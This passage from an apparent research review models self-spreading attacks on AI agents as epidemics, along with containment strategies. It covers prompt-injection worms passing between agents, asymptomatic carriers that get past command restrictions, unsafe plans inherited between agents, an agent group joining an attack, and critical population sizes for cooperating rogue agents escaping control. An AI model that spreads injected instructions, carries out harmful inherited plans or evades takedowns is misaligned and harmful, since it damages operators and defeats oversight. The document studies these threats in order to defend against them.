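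Busy channels may also lower s. *AgentWorm* acknowledges that its test channels carried no unrelated messages and had no people watching who might step in. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a busier setting, a local imitation of Moltbook, which is a social network for AI agents. The search that had worked in private conversations failed to find text that spread through posts. Agents were more suspicious, and unrelated posts diluted the message. A version that also used a script to overwrite the victim's identity file had moderate success with one model. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at spreading but no evidence of a very successful one.

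### Carriers that spread without running the payload

The projection measures transmission by the rate of complete success, which includes running the payload, but a worm can spread without its payload running. Across the five models, 73% of victims passed the instructions on, while 63% met all three conditions for complete success. The gap was largest for Kimi-K2.5, which often blocked the harmful command but still spread the worm in 55% of trials. The paper calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers."

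For ordinary OpenClaw agents, correcting 63% to 73% only raises the long-run infected share from 51% to about 55% when operators clean half the infected agents per cycle. The correction becomes decisive when a defense blocks the payload but not the worm's other functions.

The researchers tested one defense of this kind, restrictions on running commands, on four of the models. They compared it with a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in an isolated container:

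| Defense | Saved the instructions | Ran the payload | Passed the instructions on | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restrictions on running commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using the 0% success rate for command restrictions in the projection gives an R of zero. Using the 70% instead gives a long-run infected share of about 97% at 5% cleaning and 54% at 50% cleaning. The infected agents would do no damage with these payloads, but they would be ready to spread one that needed no blocked command. *AgentWorm* reports these carriers and warns against relying on command restrictions, but its projection uses the wrong success rate for that case.

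The sandbox worked because it discarded any change to the agent's configuration file when the session ended, and the test for passing the worm on took place in a new conversation. Zha and Wang's test with file writing switched off suggests that an agent might still forward hostile text in the same session it reads it, so sandboxing may protect less against a message that spreads within a session than the zero results suggest. Few operators appear to use the sandbox. None of the 36 backup configurations and 14 active deployments that the researchers found on GitHub had it enabled.

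Studies differ on how much a written warning helps. The strongest warning in the *AgentWorm* tests told agents never to change their own configuration at the request of a message, web page or add-on. It lowered the share of attacks that fully succeeded from 65% to 37%. Even with that warning, at five contacts per cycle, operators would have to clean about 65% of infected agents each cycle to stop the spread, and more if some agents counted as failures were carriers. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one paragraph about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers searched for text that could get past it.

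The attacks may explain the difference. *AgentWorm* includes malicious add-ons, which agents trusted more than messages. Its hostile instructions could also end up beside the warning in the same trusted file, and agents often followed whichever of the two was more specific. But the studies also used different models and warnings, so the cause isn't clear.

In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, warned agents often persuaded infected partners to delete the instructions. Warnings therefore raised the recovery rate γ as well as lowering the transmission rate β, whereas ordinary immunity only lowers β. As an illustration, if each infected agent met three others per cycle, infected unwarned agents in half of those meetings, and lost the infection at a rate of 0.05 per cycle, R would be 30 with no agents warned. If warned agents were merely immune, 97% of agents would need the warning to stop the spread.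 If a warned agent also cured an infected one in half of their meetings, warning about 48% would be enough.

### Assistants that share only files

The main experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* tracked which assistant infected which, so they come closer to measuring a reproduction number. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with private memory. The assistants acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit a file. A hostile file could plant instructions in one assistant's memory. That assistant could copy the instructions into a file it wrote later, and a colleague's assistant could pick them up from that file.

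Unlike the DeepSeek-V4-Flash assistants in the earlier test, these assistants had instructions to send each new file to the attacker's server, which restored the full hostile text. An assistant still had to remember the goal and start the process, but it didn't have to reproduce the full text accurately. One hostile file fully infected 21% of assistants without the server and between 32% and 73% with it, depending on the model, but the test with the server didn't include DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Blocking connections to unknown servers would at least remove the server's help.

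The researchers estimated R in three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and a schedule of 60 time steps. They planted three hostile files in each simulation and ran it once with each of four models, for 12 runs. Where they could identify a source, they traced an infection to the last file from an infected source that the assistant had read before becoming infected. They counted the infections traced to each assistant.

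| Model | R, infected in steps 0–15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Each early R value is based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest R partly because one of its 25 early cases infected 19 others. Without that case, its R would be about 1.4. The ranking doesn't match how readily the models adopted the instructions. In the main set of smaller simulations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted them nearly every time it read an infected file, while Kimi-K2.6 did so 76% of the time.

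The early values probably understate R0, since some assistants were already infected by step 15 and could not be infected again. But the researchers designed the file-sharing schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out nor take over trivially. An R above 1 in these runs therefore shows that the models can sustain spread under such a schedule. Estimating R for a real company would require knowing how often its employees' assistants read one another's files.

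Spread was limited mainly by how often clean assistants read infected files. Across the four models in the smaller simulations, 69–100% of clean assistants that read an infected file adopted its instructions, but only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger simulations, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, instead of exponentially.

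Of the 318 infected assistants in the 12 runs, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this unevenness arose because assistants infected late had little time to infect others, but 43% of those infected by step 30 still infected nobody. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Transmission was more even among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, none of which infected more than three others. Luna's very large k in the table means that the number of others each one infected varied no more than chance would produce.

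The median generation interval was 10 steps for every model. The researchers attribute this mainly to the schedule, which determined when each assistant got a turn. A step has no fixed length in hours, so the interval can't be used to calculate a doubling time for real assistants. The scheduling effect does suggest that people could slow this kind of spread by exchanging files less often.

Cleaning assistants is less effective when infected files stay in circulation. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. In another run, the infections descending from one planted file stopped for 23 steps and then resumed. The SIS model doesn't capture this, because in that model an assistant stops spreading the infection once it is clean.

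The files can be included by writing R as a product:

R = infected files written per assistant × clean readers per file × share of readers that adopt the instructions.

Suppose an infected assistant writes two infected files, each file is read by an average of 1.5 clean assistants, and 70% of those readers adopt the instructions. R is then 2.1. If the user resets the infected assistant after it writes the first file, R is still 1.05, because clean assistants keep reading that file. If screening also halved the number of readers per infected file, R would fall to about 0.53. Since a few widely read files cause much of the spread, defenders could screen those first.

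The researchers also tested a check on what assistants save to memory. A commercial classifier flagged all 104 infected memory lists in their main test and none of the 104 ordinary ones. At first it also flagged every legitimate standing instruction, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. Asking the classifier whether an instruction came from someone other than the user reduced these false alarms from 24 of 24 to 4. The check missed most false beliefs that came without an instruction, but the infection needs the instruction to spread.

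### Unsafe plans that start without an attacker

Every experiment so far began with somebody planting hostile text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, examines whether an agent's own bad decision could spread in the same way. An agent working on a legitimate task might decide to take a forbidden shortcut and describe it in a shared file, where other agents would find and follow it.

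The team's model gives each session one of four states. A susceptible session has encountered nothing unsafe. An exposed session has received an unsafe plan but hasn't acted on it or repeated it. An infected session acts on such a plan and can pass it on. A session recovers when it corrects itself or its operator isolates or resets it. A susceptible session can also become infected without any contact, which the team calls an "accidental mutation."

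If each decision has a small, independent probability p of starting an unsafe plan, the chance of at least one such seed in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if p is one in 100,000, a company whose agents make 100,000 decisions a day has a 63% chance of at least one new seed on any given day. Whether a seed spreads depends on contact, adoption and recovery, which p doesn't affect. Training that makes agents less likely to invent unsafe plans therefore reduces the number of seeds without necessarily lowering R.

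The team measured how readily agents follow a plan that is already under way. They built 20 tasks in areas such as incident response, medical communication and finance, each with a harmful action available. They gave each model a normal request, a direct request for the harmful action, or the word "Continue" after a work history that stopped just before that action. A Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote the histories.

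| Model | Harm on normal tasks | After a direct harmful request | After an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Causing no harm during ordinary work therefore did not indicate that an agent would resist an unsafe plan it inherited. It is also weak evidence about how often agents start such plans, because even with no harm in 20 trials, the true rate could be almost 14%.

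The most important part of the history was a complete, ready-to-run action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when the history stopped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, but did harm in 85% of cases when it had the whole history. With shortened histories, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases that ended with a complete action and in none of the other 38. Removing pending actions when one agent hands work to another might therefore lower adoption, though the team didn't test this as a defense.

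These experiments didn't measure contact or recovery rates, or show a plan spreading over several hops. If every agent that carried out the harmful action also passed the plan on, the measured rates would put R above 1 once a session reached between 1.1 and 2.5 others before recovering. But the experiments recorded harmful actions, not whether agents passed the plan on. An agent might pass on a plan without executing it, like the carriers in *AgentWorm*, or execute it without passing it on.

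The plan was also presented to the recipients as their own earlier work. Agents may be warier of a plan from a stranger, as they were in Papadopoulos and colleagues' imitation social network.

Participants in the Hugging Face incident had many contacts through the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per participant. But some of the agents that joined the attack may have reached the same plan independently, since they were all working on the same kind of problem.

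## Can a population that shrinks when small grow when it is large?

In the models so far, extra units never help the others, so a replicator with an R below 1 in a small test should also die out after a larger release. If the units cooperate, the larger release may not die out.

### The Allee effect

Crawley and Tanaka take their main idea from ecology. In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when growth per member rises with population size. African wild dogs, for example, hunt in packs, and *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* explains that a shrinking group of cooperative animals may lose the benefits of cooperation disproportionately fast. *Backward bifurcations and strong Allee effects in matrix models* points out that most population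 models assume the opposite, that crowding is harmful.

*Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* defines an Allee effect as weak if small populations grow slowly and strong if they shrink. A strong Allee effect therefore creates a critical population size, below which a population declines and above which it grows. Growth can also have an upper limit. In the honey bee model in *How Hives Collapse*, a hive with too few bees collapses, while a viable hive grows until deaths equal recruitment.

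### From independent attempts to a critical size

For N units that work alone, Crawley and Tanaka's model is the one described earlier. An attempt takes a time τ, succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average, while a fraction ℓ of existing units disappears (ℓ was m in the earlier formula). So

τ dN/dt = N(κq − ℓ).

The population grows if q is above ℓ/κ, whatever its size.

In the cooperative version, all N units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κN units, as if every member could then set up κ more. The equation becomes

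τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − ℓ],

and the population grows when p(N) is above ℓ/κ, the needed success rate, or p_crit. The reproduction number is p(N)/p_crit, which now rises with N. If κ is no larger than ℓ, even certain success can't produce growth.

For p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that a small increase in depth d always solves the same fraction of the cases that still fail, or dp/dd = ρ(1 − p). The failure rate therefore falls exponentially with depth while the work rises exponentially, which makes the failure rate a power of the work done. If the units explore different branches and share what they find, the work is proportional to N, and

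p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−g).

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref units that somebody has tested, and g = ρ/ln B is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the group multiplies the remaining failure rate by 2^(−g). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/g).

In their illustrative example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, growth needs 20%, and g is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raised to the power 1/0.035 it is about 28.9, and 16 times that is 463 units. The same formula gives these values at other sizes:

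| Cooperating units | Joint success rate | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.04 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 128 | 16% | 0.82 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 1.94 |

A single escaped unit would almost certainly fail in this example. The danger comes from a large group that starts out together, such as the agents a company is already running.

Growth above the threshold, which Crawley and Tanaka call "takeoff," can be very slow at first. Under the equation, with illustrative values of one attempt per day, κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, a population of 500 units takes 83 days to reach 1,000, another 51 days to reach 10,000, and 36 more to reach a million. At the start it grows by about 0.2% a day, too little to notice in a noisy count.

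### How much the critical size moves

Because 1/g is an exponent, small changes in the inputs move the critical size a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| g doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| g halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Needed success rate of 15% | 82 |
| Needed success rate of 25% | 2,900 |
| 16 units succeed 15% of the time, not 10% | 90 |

Sampling error alone can make the critical size very uncertain. If an evaluator saw 10 successes in 100 trials with 16 units, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 18%. Even if g and the needed success rate were known exactly, the critical size could then be anywhere from 37 to 2,200. Crawley and Tanaka say they don't intend the theory for precise predictions, so the example's 463 shouldn't be treated as one.

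This sensitivity can also help defenders. If they raise losses by a quarter, the success rate needed to offset those losses rises from 20% to 25%, and the critical size grows more than sixfold.

### Testing the assumptions

The most important assumption, and the easiest to overlook, is that one success adds units in proportion to the whole population. This is reasonable if the group finds a flaw in software that thousands of hosts run, because every unit can then use it. It fails if a success yields one stolen account that can pay for 16 more agents. A population of 463 would then gain an average of 3.2 units per attempt and lose 93, and no population of 16 or more could sustain itself.

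Sharing a success widely could create a threshold even without teamwork. A lone unit in the example succeeds 0.8% of the time. If 27 units tried separately, and any one success let all of them in, the group would succeed 20% of the time. This critical size of 27 is far below 463 because the calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of one model probably fail on the same targets for the same reasons, so real groups would gain less from repeated tries.

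A shared attempt also makes growth depend on chance, which the equation leaves out because it tracks averages. With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, and one success and four failures leave only 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74%, of the original population. The average holds steady because a few populations grow a great deal. For a typical population to grow, the success rate has to be about 27.5%, which requires a population of roughly 7,800 units, so the 500 units in the earlier calculation would probably shrink. The success rate needed for typical growth is close to the rate that keeps the average steady if each success adds only a small fraction to the population and losses are correspondingly small.

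Crawley and Tanaka also assume that hardware never runs short, though they suggest letting κ vary with N where it does. Suppose κ is proportional to the room left in a finite pool of hosts. If the pool has room for an illustrative 20,000 units, the population in their example grows only when it has between about 570 and 4,800 units. It levels off at about 4,800, with three-quarters of the room still free. If the pool has room for only 10,000, the population can't grow at any size, because hosts run short before cooperation has raised the success rate enough.

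Detection could have the same effect if larger groups are easier to find. If the loss fraction rose by 2% with each doubling of the population beyond 16 units, the critical size would rise to about 1,200. At 5% per doubling, every population would shrink, so there would be no critical size. A modest rise in detection can therefore cancel a collaboration gain of 0.035. But cooperation might also help agents hide, in which case losses would fall as the group grew.

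Coordination problems can also limit growth. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, useful work levels off as the group grows, perhaps because every result passes through a single evaluator. If the scale of that leveling off is set to an illustrative 1,500 units, the critical size rises to about 550, and growth is impossible if g is below about 0.026. In another variant, congestion makes very large groups less productive, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. They add that congestion would impose this upper limit only if it were unavoidable, since surplus units could otherwise sit idle or split off into separate groups.

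A population above 2,610 would shrink back to that size and stay there. But *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* describes ecological models in which a population that starts too large can go extinct, because overcrowding shrinks the next generation below the lower threshold.

### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

Crawley and Tanaka had no measurements of p(N) for replication, so they used results from other tasks. The closest in subject is SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software vulnerability. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports scores of 71.2% for the flagship version and 74.3% for a setting that runs four agents by default.

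OpenAI's charts also include results for 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results for 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort and got values of g between 0.025 and 0.069. That range alone would put the critical size in their example anywhere from 88 to 1,800. For BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, g was much higher, between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit uses only three points, and OpenAI published neither trial counts nor standard errors. Many other curves would fit equally well and give very different answers for a thousand agents.

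The largest groups come from a software task. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no central coordinator. Each claimed a piece of the work, posted its findings where the others could read them, and merged its finished code into a shared version. They all ran on the same GPT-5.6 model. The researchers used five of the hardest programs in a benchmark, and tried 1,024 agents on one of them, the document converter pandoc:

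| Agents | Tests passed, mean of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | — |
| 32 | 26.5% | — |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | — | 55.1% |

If we treat the share of tests passed as a chance of success, g would be about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, much the same as for the exploit tests. But g rose from only 0.008 between 1 and 8 agents to 0.055 between 8 and 32. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the critical size would be about 26 million at the lower value and about 135 at the higher one. An evaluator who stopped at eight agents would have concluded that teamwork hardly helped. For pandoc, g was smaller beyond 128 agents than before, which may be a sign of a plateau, though this is only one program.

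It's also doubtful that these scores translate into p(N) at all, because they give partial credit. A program that passes 55% of its tests earns 55% of the marks, but a replicator must complete every step needed to set up a new unit before it adds to the population.

Zhan and colleagues' results suggest one way the model could be too reassuring. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the hour and 8 agents by an hour and a half, while a single agent had not done so in two hours. Crawley and Tanaka hold the length of an attempt, τ, fixed. If larger groups finish sooner, fewer units disappear during each attempt, and the required success rate falls. Halving τ would lower it from 20% to about 10%, which the 16 units in the example already reach.

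A critical size doesn't require a dramatic increase in capability. In the example, 29 times as many agents only double the success rate, and that is enough to turn decline into growth. A critical size could therefore exist even if Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is right to doubt that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic increases in capability. But if coordination overhead cancels the gain entirely, which Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge has happened on some tasks, then g is zero and there is no critical size.

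The published multi-agent tests on cybersecurity tasks that Crawley and Tanaka found used at most 16 agents. By then OpenAI had run about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow whose solution it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Those agents were doing mathematics, so their number doesn't measure their ability to spread, but it shows that deployments have become much larger than the tests. At every value of g fitted to the exploit tests, a group of 10,000 would pass the 20% mark in the example, while the tested group of 16 reaches only half of it.

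### Testing larger groups and raising deployment sizes slowly

Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming," which means testing larger and larger groups in controlled environments and measuring how their success at hacking or smuggling out model weights changes with group size. They also propose "population pacing," which means increasing deployments gradually and keeping them below the estimated critical size. Developers would re-estimate that size for each generation of models, since a population of more capable models needs fewer units to start growing.

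There is a strong case for larger tests even if the formula is wrong, because a test with 128 or 1,024 agents would show directly whether success on the relevant tasks keeps rising, levels off or falls. The tests would be expensive, as Crawley and Tanaka admit, and would measure only part of what determines the critical size. A laboratory can measure p(N) in a sandbox, but κ and ℓ depend on how much hardware a real break-in yields and how quickly real owners respond.

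Pacing is harder to put into practice. A cautious developer would have to plan for the highest plausible g and the lowest plausible needed success rate. With g at 0.069 and a needed rate of 15%, the critical size in the example is 37. A company that already runs thousands of agents is unlikely to accept such a low limit based on a toy model.

N counts cooperating units, so the number of agents deployed may also be the wrong thing to limit. In the Hugging Face incident, the message board turned about 1,200 separate agents into a cooperating group. A developer who tracked only the number of agents deployed would have seen no change. Limiting the channels between agents seems more practical. In the example, 1,000 cooperating units have an R of 1.11, but if defenders split them into four groups of 250 that can't communicate with each other, R falls to 0.91 in each group.

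Neither proposal constrains someone who downloads an open-weight model and starts as many copies as they can pay for. A critical size would at least make it easier for defenders to deal with such a release. When R doesn't depend on population size, removing 60% of the units once only delays the growth. In the example, cutting 1,000 units to 400 would make the population shrink, although with daily attempts and the same illustrative losses it would still take about two months to halve.

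## What contained earlier computer worms, and would it contain adaptive agents?

Security teams responded to earlier large worm outbreaks by patching machines, filtering traffic, isolating infected hosts and cutting attackers off from the machines they controlled. These measures often came too late to prevent most of the infections. Records of the outbreaks show how well epidemic models describe real worms and how quickly a defense has to act.

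### Fitting the models to Code Red

On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random and broke into any machine that had a particular flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Random targeting is close to the even mixing that simple epidemic models assume, so Code Red was a good test of those models.

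Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modeled the outbreak with the logistic equation

da/dt = Ka(1 − a),

where a is the infected share of vulnerable servers and K is the number of servers that one infected server breaks into per hour at the start. This is the SIR model without removal, so K is the transmission rate β, and γ is zero. With K at 1.8, the curve closely followed the rise in probes (attempts to connect) that reached one organization's network.

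Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept going. They started a second outbreak on August 1, when the worm's code allowed it to spread again. This time K was only about 0.7. Random probes find a target less often when there are fewer targets, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of what it was in the first outbreak.

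The logistic model can't produce a decline in infections. It implied that Code Red had infected nearly every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC on July 19, but it could not explain why the number of probes then fell over the last few hours of the day. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall by adding two factors. People patched, cleaned or disconnected more machines as they heard about the worm, and the worm's own traffic overloaded routers, which slowed further infections. In their model, the transmission rate falls as the infected share I/N rises:

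β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)³.

This version reproduced the decline and estimated the infected share at only about 60% by 19:00. That figure is uncertain because Zou and colleagues chose several parameters to make the curve fit. The removals are better established. More than 150,000 of roughly 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before the midnight cutoff. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, also attributed part of the gap between the logistic curve and its own data to repaired or isolated machines.

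Unlike the logistic model, a model with removal also gives a value for R0. Zou and colleagues used an initial transmission rate of 0.8 and a removal rate of 0.05, so R0 was 16. If that is roughly right, fixing 60% of the servers would still have left R above 6, which is consistent with the second outbreak.

### Slammer outran its defenders

Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that its population doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red (the logistic fit implies 23 minutes). Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

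The worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send it to thousands of addresses a second without waiting for replies. Its growth followed the logistic curve until its traffic saturated the networks, the kind of congestion Zou and colleagues had added to their model.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Blocking was unusually easy because the worm used a port that few essential services needed. Blocking relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since nearly all the vulnerable machines were already infected. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

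### Why Conficker and Mirai lasted

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Infected machines checked a list of web domains, which changed every day, for instructions. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those domains, which cut most of the machines off from the attackers.

Cutting off the attackers didn't clean the infected machines or stop the worm from copying itself. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years later. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the worm. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, and countries with national cleanup programs did no better than others.

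Asghari and colleagues tried epidemic models on these data but abandoned them because constant rates were implausible over six years and, for some countries, different combinations of parameters fit equally well. The second problem makes it hard to choose a remedy, because a 37% annual decline gives only the difference between the removal and transmission rates. The worm might have stopped spreading, with machines staying infected for about two years on average, or owners might have cleaned their machines after ten weeks on average, while new infections replaced about 90% of those cleaned. In the first case, the obvious remedy is faster cleaning. In the second, preventing reinfection would make infections fall much faster than they did. Two internet providers reported that some customers caught Conficker again soon after cleaning.

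Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016 by trying common factory passwords. Restarting a device removed the worm but left the password unchanged, so the device could be reinfected, as in the SIS model. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) estimated that the number of infected devices initially doubled every 75 minutes, then leveled off at 200,000 to 300,000. In the SIS model, the infected share of vulnerable devices levels off at 1 − 1/R0, so calculating R0 from Mirai's plateau also requires the total number of vulnerable devices.

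In November 2016 a new variant of Mirai exploited a flaw in home routers, and the number of infected devices jumped to 600,000, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues think prompt patching by Deutsche Telekom best explains the first part of that fall. Some of the longer decline was concentrated in a few networks, including one in Colombia where infections fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the operators had intervened. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reports that a security company found 34,062 addresses still showing signs of infection between July and September 2017.

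### How fast a quarantine has to be

During the Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days for most machines to get the patch. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues therefore studied how quickly defenders would have to block a worm's traffic to contain it without patching. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion internet addresses, with each infected machine probing ten random addresses a second. They called a defense completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it held infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

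One study compared two ways of blocking a worm. With address blacklisting, machines ignore all traffic from addresses known to be infected. With content filtering, they reject any traffic that contains a recognizable piece of the worm. If every machine took part, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes of each infection to contain the worm, while filtering had to start within two hours of the outbreak.

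The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number. A random probe hits a vulnerable machine about once in 11,930 tries, which takes just under 20 minutes at ten probes a second. If blacklisting silences each machine after a time t, then

R = βt = t/(20 minutes),

which is below 1 only when t is less than 20 minutes. Content filtering has no such threshold because one signature blocks every copy at once. Its two-hour limit is roughly how long the worm takes to reach 1% of the machines in an unusually fast outbreak.

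Both time limits are shorter for faster worms. To keep a worm that makes 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10% of machines, blacklisting has to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes.

Moore and colleagues then tested filtering that covered only part of the internet, with a reaction time of two hours:

| Who filters traffic | Paths between vulnerable machines covered | Machines infected after 24 hours |
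|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 75% | Over 25% |
| The 20 best-connected providers | 95% | Under half |
| The 40 best-connected providers | 98% | Under 5% |

Even instant filtering by the 100 best-connected providers could not hold infections below 18% when the worm sent 100 probes a second. Infected machines in the simulation never recovered, so the worm kept spreading over the few paths the filters didn't cover. Filtering lowers the transmission rate β, but any remaining spread keeps growing when the recovery rate γ is zero. If machines were also being cleaned, the same filtering might bring the reproduction number R below 1.

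### What share of hosts needs protection

Suppose defenders make a share v of hosts immune before an outbreak, choosing them at random. A share v of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail, so the reproduction number becomes R0(1 − v). It falls below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R0.

Defenders would have to protect 29% of hosts if R0 is 1.4, 76% if it is 4.2, and 94% if it is 16, the value implied by Zou and colleagues' rates for Code Red. The same formula gave the share of units that defenders have to detect. Defenders may need to protect far fewer hosts if they know which ones are hubs, as shown earlier.

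Defenders have to protect a larger share of hosts when the protection is imperfect. If 30% of the attempts that would succeed against an unprotected host still succeed against a protected one, defenders have to protect 41% of hosts at an R0 of 1.4. At an R0 of 4.2, they can't reach the threshold even by protecting every host.

### Hosts with several weaknesses

A patched machine may still be exposed to an agent that can look for another way in, so how much patching helps depends on how many weaknesses each machine has.

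Suppose, for illustration, that hosts have three usable weaknesses each on average and that these are scattered at random. The number per host then follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of hosts with at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number per host. Fixing weaknesses at random gives:

| Weaknesses fixed | Average left per host | Hosts still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 95% |
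| A third | 2 | 86% |
| 62% | 1.1 | 68% |
| 79% | 0.6 | 48% |

Fixing a third of all weaknesses barely reduces the number of exposed hosts, and halving that number requires fixing about 79% of weaknesses. If R is proportional to the share of hosts exposed, and is 1.4 when that share is 95%, defenders have to fix 62% of weaknesses to bring R down to 1. If R starts at 4.2 instead, they have to fix 91%.

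The result assumes that weaknesses are spread randomly across hosts and that the agent can exploit every one it meets. In practice, weaknesses probably cluster on badly maintained machines. With the same average of three per host but strong clustering (a dispersion k of 0.5), only 62% of hosts are exposed before any patching. If the agent can exploit only one weakness in five, the average number it can use per host falls from 3 to 0.6, and fixing a third of weaknesses reduces the number of exposed hosts by 27% instead of 9%. Patching therefore loses much of its effect as agents become able to exploit more weaknesses.

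Some earlier worms also had several ways to spread. Staniford and colleagues list five for Nimda, a worm from September 2001 that got past many firewalls by email. Variants of Mirai later probed for 11 protocols beyond the original one. But people had to write each of those attacks in advance, whereas Guan and colleagues report that their AI worm can use a vulnerability within hours of its disclosure.

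### Takedowns that remove many units at once

The models so far mostly remove units one at a time. A takedown removes many at once, for example when a vendor closes an account that hundreds of units share or defenders seize a server they all depend on. Losing many units at once affects growth differently from losing the same number separately.

Suppose a population grows by 5% a day between takedowns. Takedowns come at unpredictable times, once every 30 days on average, and each removes 80% of the units. Averaged over time, they remove 80%/30, or about 2.7%, per day, so the expected population still grows by about 2.3% a day.

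But a typical population shrinks slightly. In 30 days, growth multiplies it by about 4.5, and one takedown then leaves a fifth of that, or 90% of the original number. This amounts to a decline of about 0.4% a day:

0.05 + ln(0.2)/30 ≈ −0.004.

The two results differ because some months have no takedown. Starting from 100 units, the possible outcomes after 30 days are:

| Takedowns | Probability | Units left |
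|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 448 |
| 1 | 37% | 90 |
| 2 | 18% | 18 |
| 3 or more | 8% | Under 4 |

The average is about 201 units, although most populations end the month smaller than they began. The gap between the average and the typical outcome is much wider after 360 days. The median population falls to about a quarter of its starting size, but about 2% of populations undergo five or fewer takedowns and grow at least 20,000-fold, unless they run out of hosts first.

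Larger takedowns slow the growth of the typical population much more than that of the expected, or average, population. If each one removed 90% of units, the typical population would shrink by 2.7% a day, but the expected population would still grow by 2%. Even if each takedown removed every unit, the expected population would grow by 1.7% a day, because the average includes the increasingly rare cases in which no takedown has yet occurred. More frequent takedowns make long gaps less likely, and at 80% removal the expected population shrinks if they come more often than once every 16 days on average. Regular timing also helps, because if takedowns removed 80% of units exactly every 30 days, every population would shrink by 10% per cycle.

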